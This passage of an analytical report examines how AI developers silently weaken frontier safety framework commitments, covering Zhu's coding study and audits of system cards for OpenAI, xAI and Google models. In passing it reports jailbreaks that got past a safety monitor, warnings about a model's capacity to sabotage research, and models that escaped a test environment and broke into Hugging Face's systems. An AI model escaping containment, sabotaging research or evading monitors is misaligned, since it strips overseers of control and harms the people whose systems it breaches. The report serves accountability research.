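Selection bias is a bigger problem. Analysts write about surprising or alarming changes, usually at famous companies, and not about clauses that stayed the same. Adler showed that OpenAI left one important change out of its changelog. Without a count of all the changes, that could be one omission in five or one in fifty. The two cases are also weak evidence that Anthropic is candid about its revisions and OpenAI isn't, because OpenAI announced the end of its persuasion category in plain terms, and Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear risks.

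Gallagher's broader conclusion has the same weakness. She writes that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, they "seem to give way". Testing this would require a list of all such conflicts, including those in which the developer kept its commitment. Karnofsky believes that the RSP led Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for weapons development than they would otherwise have been. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but even if he is right, a dashboard of changes and violations would omit this example.

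Some of these reports come from people who are also campaigning. The Midas Project describes its work as including efforts to "counter corporate propaganda", and Gallagher's article calls for minimum standards and independent verification. The campaigning may affect what the article includes, though not the accuracy of its quotations. Gallagher describes the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment without mentioning the old escape clause, the Risk Reports or the roadmap, all of which GovAI covers. A reader can correct for these omissions by reading both versions of the policy. Correcting for the choice of cases takes much more work, because it requires tracing every promise in the old version, including those nobody complained about.

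## Tracing every commitment from one version to the next

Adler showed that OpenAI had left an important change out of the changelog for its April 2025 revision. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu later counted 42 material changes to OpenAI's commitments in that revision and found that OpenAI had clearly announced 18, mentioned the general topic of another 14, and left out 10.

Zhu made the same count for seven other revisions, by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, and traced four more by xAI, which published no account of its changes. The study covers every promise in a document, including those nobody complained about, so it can estimate the share of changes that developers leave unannounced, which Zhu calls the silent revision rate.

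### The corpus

The corpus contains 43 framework files. Thirty-one are labelled versions from the twelve developers, nine are files that a developer replaced without changing the label, and three are Korean texts of Naver's framework. Zhu also collected nine companion documents to check whether a promise missing from a new version had moved elsewhere. A further set of documents contains the developers' own accounts of their revisions, excluding employees' personal posts.

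The seven developers with more than one version made nineteen revisions, of which Zhu traced twelve. Five of the seven omitted revisions are Anthropic's and came with a redline, which Zhu treats as full disclosure because it shows every edit. The other two are Anthropic's small revision of March 2025 and Google DeepMind's first revision, from February 2025. Both had published accounts, and the paper doesn't explain why it leaves them out, although it calls the corpus a census.

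### How a sentence becomes a data point

Zhu lists the commitments in the older version of a framework and, for each one, looks for the passage in the newer version that covers the same subject. Zhu codes the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searches the newer version for commitments with no predecessor and codes them as added. The twelve revisions produced 710 coded rows.

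A reworded commitment counts as retained if it hasn't changed on any of the six dimensions in Zhu's codebook, such as its scope or its strength on the obligation ladder. Counting every edit, which Zhu considered, would have given a corrected typo the same weight as a lost commitment. Scoring both versions against Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria would have missed changes to any commitment that the criteria don't cover.

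The choice of matching passage can affect how a commitment is coded. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Zhu matches this to a passage in version 2.0 in which Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and codes the pause commitment as weakened without announcement in October 2024. But Zhu also quotes a passage from version 2.2 in which Anthropic promises to pause training until its security is adequate. Anthropic had therefore narrowed its original promise to pause but hadn't dropped it.

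For each material change, Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu counts the change as announced. Meta's changelog passes because it lists the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

A change is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or its general topic but not what happened to it. When Google DeepMind published version 3.0, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. One of the changes made its threshold for AI research vaguer by removing the "2x" example. The announcement pointed readers to the right part of the framework, but most would probably have expected a more precise definition.

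A change is silent if the developer published an account of the revision that doesn't mention even the general topic of the change. Zhu uses a separate code if the developer published no account.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ the number that are silent and $P$ the number that are partially announced. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced version 2.2, has 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them and partially announced 31, and the other 27 are silent:

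$$\frac{27 + 31}{86} = 0.67 \qquad\qquad \frac{27}{86} = 0.31$$

One of the 27 involves Anthropic's promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline ones, even though it hadn't yet worked out the exact thresholds. Version 3.0 has no such promise, and Zhu found no mention of its removal in Anthropic's account. Anthropic had said its announcement covered "some of the thinking behind the changes", so it never claimed the account was complete.

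The strict rate still counts a change as announced if the developer announced only a general class of changes that includes it. Version 2.2 contained the promise that "we will delete model weights" in certain security situations, and version 3.0 doesn't. Zhu first coded this change as partially announced, then changed it to announced because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That phrase conveys a general loosening, but readers couldn't tell from it that the promise to delete weights had been removed. The strict rate would be higher if developers had to identify each changed promise individually.

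### OpenAI's promise of outside access

One of OpenAI's 42 changes shows how the coding works. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed three accountability measures: independent audits, external access and safety drills. Under external access, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models more thoroughly.

The sentence counts as a commitment because OpenAI is the subject and the verb is "will". Zhu files it under third-party involvement, one of nine categories in the codebook.

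Finding the matching passage is harder, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has no clause on research or government access. The closest is a hedged promise to have third parties evaluate a model if OpenAI decides it warrants deeper testing. The first round of coding treated the old promise as removed. Three later rounds matched it to this clause, so Zhu changed the code to weakened. Either code is defensible. Evaluating a model is one reason to want access to it, but the new clause doesn't mention governments or cover researchers who want to study a model for their own purposes.

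The change is material because OpenAI previously promised access for model releases in general, and now promises outside evaluation only for the deployments it selects.

The last step is to check OpenAI's account of the changes. Two of the twelve changelog items refer to experts who help OpenAI develop threat models or take part in its deeper tests, but none refers to outside access. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked external researchers for their help with the framework but didn't mention their access to models. The change therefore counts as silent under both forms of the rate.

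The old promise was also weaker than it looks when quoted alone. Below the list, OpenAI added that decisions on all three measures would follow its standard process, in which its leadership makes the final decision unless the board overrules it. OpenAI may have given outsiders just as much access after April 2025 as before, but they can no longer cite a promise of it.

### How much developers leave unannounced

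The table shows Zhu's results for the eight revisions that had an account. The "weakened" column includes removed and relocated commitments.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
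| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to Feb 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

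Together, these revisions contain 392 material changes. The strict rate is 64% (252 changes) and the lenient rate is 30% (118). The difference is the 134 changes, about a third of the total, that are partially announced. A reader would know roughly where to look for these but not what to expect.

Zhu gives a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 69% for the strict rate. That range is too narrow because Zhu treats the 392 changes as independent, when many come from the same revision and changelog. Treating each revision as a single observation gives an average of 66% and an interval of roughly 56 to 76%. This wider interval still supports the finding that developers fail to clearly announce more than half of their material changes.

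The strict rate also depends on what counts as one change. If Zhu groups the changes by section and counts a section as announced when the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. If a section instead counts as silent when most of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58%. The 64% figure is probably the better one for someone who relies on a particular promise, because an announced change elsewhere in the section wouldn't help them.

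The lenient rate is much less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined every row where repeat runs of the coding had disagreed with the existing codes, which moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers clearly announce only a minority of their changes. The number of other changes they at least hint at depends heavily on how generously the coder reads a changelog.

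xAI has no rate. It made 88 material changes over four revisions, and because it published no account of any of them, Zhu leaves them out of the calculation. In June 2026, for instance, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, a rate below one in two on a test called MASK, and replaced it with a general promise to determine whether each risk is acceptable. Counting all 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. These figures may be more useful to a regulator, since otherwise a developer could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

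### Lists, announcements and redlines

Zhu expected a list of changes to be more informative than an announcement in prose. The strict rate is indeed lower for itemised accounts (61%) than for narrative ones (70%), but with eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. To test this, Zhu calculated the difference for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narrative. About 13% of these labellings produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the study does not establish that either form is better.

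Longer accounts aren't clearly better either. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words and announced 14 of the version's 27 changes, the best result in the table. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about forty times as long and covers a third of that version's changes.

Zhu argues that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length. The strict rate tends to fall as the number of items rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But with only eight revisions, the correlation would have to reach about −0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Dividing the number of items by the number of material changes also shrinks the correlation to −0.13. A developer that lists more items probably tells readers more, but these data are weak evidence for that.

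Revisions published with a redline have a silent-change rate of zero by construction. To check whether this was fair, Zhu traced one such revision in full, from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had weakened four commitments and added one, and the redline marks all five changes. Without the redline, two of the five would count as silent under the strict reading.

On its policy page, Anthropic described this revision as two clarifications that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits "for style and clarity". One of the changes it left out, both there and in the policy's changelog, concerns which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. This affects what the company has to disclose, though Anthropic may well consider it a small change, and readers could find it only in the redline.

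Anthropic's redline shows fifteen edited passages, six of them editorial, but doesn't indicate which of the others matter. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic never stated publicly whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Zhu normally counts a change without a stated direction as only partially announced, but makes an exception for redlines because they show both wordings. The exception is reasonable, but a redline mostly saves readers time, since anyone with both versions could make the same comparison.

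### Whether frameworks are getting weaker

Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, Zhu finds that 230 of 306 traced changes (75%) weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out. It falls to 70% when Zhu excludes changes that both loosen and tighten a commitment, which the codebook counts as weakened. Weakened commitments outnumber strengthened ones in nine of the twelve revisions.

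The 306 changes to existing commitments don't include the 173 commitments that developers added. By the counts in Zhu's main results table, the twelve revisions contain 480 material changes, of which 48% weaken a commitment, 16% strengthen one and 36% add one. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weaken them, but it would be wrong to say this of all changes.

Which figure is better depends on the question. New commitments do little for someone who relied on an existing one. Of the 710 rows, 536 are commitments from older versions. Developers kept 230 of these unchanged, strengthened 76, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 230. An existing commitment was therefore about as likely to lose force in a revision as to stay unchanged.

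But these figures can't establish that a whole framework became weaker. In version 2, Meta weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Counting can't determine whether the 57 new commitments outweigh the loss of "Do not release", since one important promise may matter more than dozens of procedural ones. Not every addition is an improvement either, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a developer "may" do something. The count may also overstate Naver's additions, because its 2024 framework is publicly available in English only as a summary page.

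The paper's main table implies 307 traced changes, but the text and a later table give 306. The difference is in Google DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to 3.0. The row total is also off by one, since 536 older commitments and 173 additions make 709, not 710. Most likely, Zhu first coded one commitment as new, then matched it to an older one and recoded it as strengthened. The error is trivial because the share is 75% either way.

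Other researchers also found commitments getting weaker. In July 2026, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) accused companies of "moving goalposts", because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the December edition of Stelling and colleagues' study, found that some commitments appeared to have weakened "without clear justification". Zhu's study mostly lacks human judgements like these, but they concern particular commitments, so they can't confirm a figure of 75%.

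### Whether developers hide the weakened promises

Zhu also reports that developers are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakening changes silently (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthening changes (28 of 54). The odds of a change being silent are about twice as high if it weakens a commitment (odds ratio 2.12). If both kinds of change were equally likely to be silent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.022).

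This would be the study's most damaging finding for developers if it held up, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Developers fail to mention 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). When they do mention changes, they describe the weakened commitments less clearly. They clearly announce only 30% of weakened commitments, compared with 48% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind's "sharpened" is an example of an unclear description. This is still a legitimate complaint, but a milder one than saying that developers hide weakened commitments.

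The p-value of 0.022 also depends on treating all 241 changes as independent. Zhu rejects this assumption when comparing itemised and narrative accounts, noting that Fisher's test "overstates precision" because changes cluster within revisions, but uses the same test here without a correction. The paper reports that the gap has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the seven are also weak evidence. In Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, the percentages are 77% and 75%, and the 75% is three changes out of four.

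Most of the gap comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, all 23 weakened commitments are silent on the strict reading, compared with 6 of the 17 strengthened ones. Among the other five developers, 65% of weakened commitments (107 of 164) and 59% of strengthened ones (22 of 37) are silent, a difference well within the range of chance. Zhu checks how the 75% figure changes when each developer is left out, but doesn't report the same check for this gap. The data therefore support a criticism of Google DeepMind's accounts much better than a criticism of the whole industry.

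### Who did the coding

Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, under Zhu's direction, and also the reliability checks. Their codes agreed well on whether a change was material and what had happened to the commitment, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change. The silent revision rate depends on that last judgement.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had done none of the main coding, coded a sample of fifty rows. On the 33 rows where a coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent, their alphas against Zhu's codes were 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. With so few rows, the true values could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

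Almost all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. They make little difference to the overall strict rate, which for the same fifty rows is 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. But they matter for the claim about weakened promises, because the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments depends on that distinction.

Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disputed rows, which gave plenty of opportunity for unconscious bias. The paper's defence, that the first round of corrections "ran against the strict finding", is incorrect. Of the 56 announcement codes that Zhu changed in that round, 46 went from silent to partially announced, which has no effect on the strict rate, and eight went from announced to partially announced, which raises it. The later re-examination lowered the strict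 rate slightly, so there is no sign that Zhu pushed the result upwards overall.

Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic also raises an obvious concern about bias. The company's two traced revisions have a combined strict rate of 62%, against 66% for the other developers, and a lenient rate of 24%, against 35%. Anthropic may just write better changelogs, since it publishes far more text about its revisions than most of its competitors. A person, or a model from another company, could start to check for bias by recoding the fifty-row sample.

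### Files replaced under the same label

The silent revision rate compares labelled versions, so it does not count edits that a developer makes to a file without giving it a new label. Only two of the edits in the nine replaced files are material. Meta made both in March 2025, changing its framework's scope and the trigger for its promise not to release a model.

These edits can distort later comparisons. Zhu's comparison of Meta's versions 1.1 and 2 quotes the original February file. Any March 2025 change that Meta kept would therefore look like part of the April 2026 revision.

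Some edits that Zhu considers immaterial could still interest an auditor. In August 2025, two days after publishing its framework, xAI replaced the file. The only change was the removal of "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a sentence listing the organisations with which xAI had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. The sentence describes past work, so it isn't a commitment. But readers of the first file would have thought that a government body had helped, and xAI didn't explain why it removed the name.

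### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu offers two explanations for the results, both from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan developed in a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only part of the work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have built up. On this account, the people who write a safety framework's changelog describe the changes they intended, theme by theme, and miss many of the individual promises that changed, even if nobody is hiding anything.

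Structural secrecy is consistent with the large share of changes that developers partially announce, typically in changelog lines such as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence". But it does not explain why weakened promises would be less visible than strengthened ones.

Zhu draws on decoupling, a concept from the work of John Meyer and Brian Rowan and, later, Nils Brunsson. They describe organisations that separate the formal structure they show to outsiders from what they actually do. Such an organisation would likely publicise new safeguards and say less about the ones it has loosened. Zhu does not infer intent, and accepts that the people who write a changelog may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed.

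The case for decoupling rests on a gap that is small on the lenient reading and comes mainly from one developer. Added commitments also fit it poorly. If developers wanted to show off their additions, they should announce most of them, but 62% are silent on the strict reading, which is closer to the figure for weakened commitments than to the one for strengthened commitments.

Losses may also be less visible for a simpler reason. Someone who writes a changelog by going through the new version can easily overlook what was removed. Of the 31 removals, 23 (74%) were silent, which fits this explanation, though it fits decoupling equally well. Structural secrecy seems the better explanation for most of what Zhu found, because it requires only that a complete changelog is tedious to write and that nobody has to write one.

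### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty." A developer that revises its framework would have to list every material change to a commitment and state whether each change made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under the current rules in California and the EU, a few general sentences can be enough.

SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions more transparent so far. The strict rate is 60% for the three revisions published before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five published since. With so few revisions, by different companies, the increase isn't evidence that the law made things worse.

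The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding which changes are material. If developers decided this themselves, as they initially do under SB 53, they could leave out changes they would rather not discuss. Zhu's six dimensions could serve as a legal definition of a material change. The Claude models applied them consistently, but lawyers defending a client might not.

Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. That works for small revisions but much less well for large ones. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions (the paper says seven), but not for version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line, and readers would still have to find the 86 material changes themselves. Zhu also warns that developers could use redlines to comply in form only, by marking every edit without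 identifying the material ones. It would be better to require both a list of material changes and a redline, so that readers can check whether the list is complete.

Compiling such a list would not take much work. A list for version 3.0 would have 86 entries, and the people who drafted the revision should already know most of them. A developer may worry more that critics will go through the list and attack each weakened promise, as Karnofsky fears. But if every developer had to publish such a list, none could avoid criticism by keeping quiet about the promises it had weakened.

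The EU could test the idea without new legislation. Its AI Office already receives the updated frameworks and their changelogs, so it could calculate the silent revision rate and ask a company about any change missing from the changelog.

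## Checking frameworks against system cards and compliance documents

Zhu compared each framework with its earlier versions. An auditor can also compare a framework with the system cards that the developer publishes while the framework is in force. Of all public documents, system cards give the closest view of how a developer applies its rules to a real model.

### From trigger to reported consequence

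Most of the important commitments in a framework consist of a trigger, such as a capability threshold, and a consequence. The auditor copies both, along with any limit on scope, such as "before external deployment", from the version in force when the developer released the model. The model's system card should contain the developer's finding on whether the model met the trigger. The auditor needs to copy the exact wording of this finding, since the developer may say only that it cannot rule the threshold out, as OpenAI first reported for Astra.

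The auditor next looks in the system card for each promised consequence. The developer may report that it did what it promised, report doing something weaker, argue that the promise did not apply, or not mention the promise. If the card and the framework seem not to match, the auditor checks the rest of the framework for relevant definitions and exceptions.

If a system card doesn't mention a safeguard, that is only weak evidence that the developer didn't implement it. For example, OpenAI says the account of cyber safeguards in one of its cards is a public summary of an internal report, with some details removed because they could help attackers.

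### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests.

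In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists four consequences for a model at that level.

| Consequence in the framework | What OpenAI reports in the card |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A general paragraph on access control, hardening and monitoring |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account restrictions and identity checks |
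| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that OpenAI considers inadequate for this purpose, and a note that the framework did not require the safeguards |
| Contributions to cyberdefence tools and policy | A trusted-access programme for defenders, and a free security tool for some open-source projects |

The security paragraph refers to the theft of model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product, so OpenAI probably reused the text from an earlier card. The controls may well protect every model, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI reviewed them for this one.

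OpenAI reports on the misuse safeguards in much more detail, including their failures. Testers found six universal jailbreaks (methods that consistently got harmful answers past the automated monitor), and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to hold back the release over the testers' jailbreaks and concluded that the risk was sufficiently minimised. Since OpenAI never defined that standard, an auditor can confirm that it reported these safeguards but not that they were good enough.

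The dispute is about misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. OpenAI monitors its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and concedes that this does not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the internal document meant to set out how safeguards address each risk.

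In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It could be read to mean that every model at High for cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards before internal use. OpenAI meant to require them only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

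This does not match the card's introduction, where OpenAI describes the High classification as "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher also points out the mismatch.

### The allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. A spokesperson added that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

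The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, because the company's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Other readers mostly sided with The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed, and reported that Steven Adler had examined OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing. Adler and Mowshowitz had both criticised the framework before, so they were not neutral readers.

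The best evidence for OpenAI's claim of ambiguity comes from another critic, AI Lab Watch, which reviewed version 2 well before the dispute. It wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It added in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". AI Lab Watch considers OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and had no reason to invent an excuse for it.

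### Which reading the framework supports

OpenAI bases its reading on the column of the framework's table that describes the risk. There, OpenAI explains that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The requirement is in the next column, and OpenAI limited it to "large-scale internal deployment" but not to autonomous models.

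The risk column gives OpenAI a reasonable argument. Section 4.2 of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise "the associated risk". If that risk arises only when a model is autonomous, a model without autonomy doesn't pose it, so the safeguards have nothing to minimise.

But this reading fits badly with Appendix C.2, where OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that it has met the misalignment standard. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is that the model fails long-range autonomy tests. If the requirement to meet the standard covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim.

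OpenAI's list of research categories, which are capabilities it studies but doesn't formally track, creates a similar difficulty. The potential response listed for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report for any model that is High in a tracked category. That would already cover a model with both long-range autonomy and High cyber capability. On OpenAI's reading, the separate cyber requirement therefore adds very little, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make a clause redundant.

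These arguments depend on OpenAI having drafted the framework carefully, and it may not have. Appendix C.2 contains an obvious editing error, in which the text of one claim runs into the next. The Midas Project's reading is still better, because the appendix removes most of the doubt that a reader could fairly have about the requirement from the table alone.

The main practical difference between the readings is where they place the burden of proof. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must either show that a model at High lacks autonomy or protect against misalignment in some other way. On OpenAI's reading, it has no duty until there is evidence that the model is autonomous, and OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test for this. A model could therefore come to need the safeguards without anyone noticing.

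Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI can't rule out autonomy, it should treat the model as autonomous. OpenAI applied this rule to the cyber threshold in the same system card.

The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The only proxy test OpenAI names is TerminalBench, on which Mowshowitz reports a score of 77.3%, up from 64% for the previous version. OpenAI doesn't specify what score would indicate long-range autonomy.

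On the other side, the security company Irregular tested the model on realistic cyberattacks that required planning over several stages, and it completed none of them. OpenAI could have used this result in a Safeguards Report to argue that the model lacked autonomy. But Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that its growing ability to sabotage research might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. OpenAI would have had to address that warning.

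OpenAI therefore didn't report meeting its misalignment standard, but the better reading of its framework required it to meet that standard. This doesn't prove that OpenAI violated SB 53. A court might accept that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It would also have to decide whether OpenAI's use of the model was "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define, although OpenAI has not publicly relied on this point.

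### After the dispute

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but ten months later version 2 still seems to be in force, with the disputed clause unchanged. The system card for a later model at the High level, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, again has a section on misalignment and internal deployment, so an auditor can track the company's position across releases.

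The question came up again in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity and that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. Because of the break-in, even OpenAI's narrower reading seemed to require safeguards for the newer models, though the break-in is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

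Johnston also thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold, though he acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. A model can reach it by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", but it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. When a trigger is this vague, an auditor can't establish whether the consequence was due.

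In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Appendix C.2 had suggested both kinds of measure sixteen months earlier. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web.

### Grok Code Fast 1

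The xAI case is simpler because its framework set a numerical limit for deployment. According to Gallagher, the framework, published in August 2025, barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no such exception. She adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks.

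xAI might have had a good reason to treat coding models differently, since a test of what a model tells people may reveal little about how it writes software. In that case, it should have put the exception in its framework and chosen another test for those models. Announcing an exception only when a model exceeds the limit makes the limit useless to anyone who wants to predict what the company will do. OpenAI could at least find support for its extra condition elsewhere in its framework.

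xAI's next example, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, so she must mean the rate of dishonesty. The slip is worth correcting because a model that was honest only 49% of the time could have exceeded the limit. If the score was 49% dishonesty, xAI complied with its rule by a single percentage point. The later removal of the limit, which Zhu found in the June 2026 revision, means that nobody can repeat this check on newer models.

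### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

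That looks like a material increase, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Some of the difference may come from the extra reasoning time, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test for dangerous abilities, although a large improvement in general reasoning is a good reason to rerun the tests that do.

When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Both answers may be true, but the first left out the additional evaluations, which is an important omission.

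A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the evaluations Google had pointed to were of the previous model. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it.

The quoted commitment is to evaluate the model, not to publish the results, so Google may have kept it. Mowshowitz complained that Google had released the update with "zero safety discussions whatsoever". Without a card for the update, outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that the evaluations took place. The case is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of a broken commitment.

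### OpenAI's two frameworks

An auditor can also compare two policies that a company has in force at the same time. The policies contradict each other if the company cannot follow both, or if they make incompatible claims about the same fact. A strict rule in one policy and a looser rule in the other are compatible, because the company can satisfy both by following the strict one.

OpenAI has had two such policies since May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework.

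| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting baseline legal requirements |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | One of four "systemic" risks |
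| Highest cyber threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Mitigations that are "appropriate", with no explicit instruction to halt |

The two documents seem inconsistent on manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control in the other document.

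In practice, OpenAI's approach hardly changed. In the newer document, it argues that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. It already handled persuasion in a similar way, through rules for its products and investigations of misuse.

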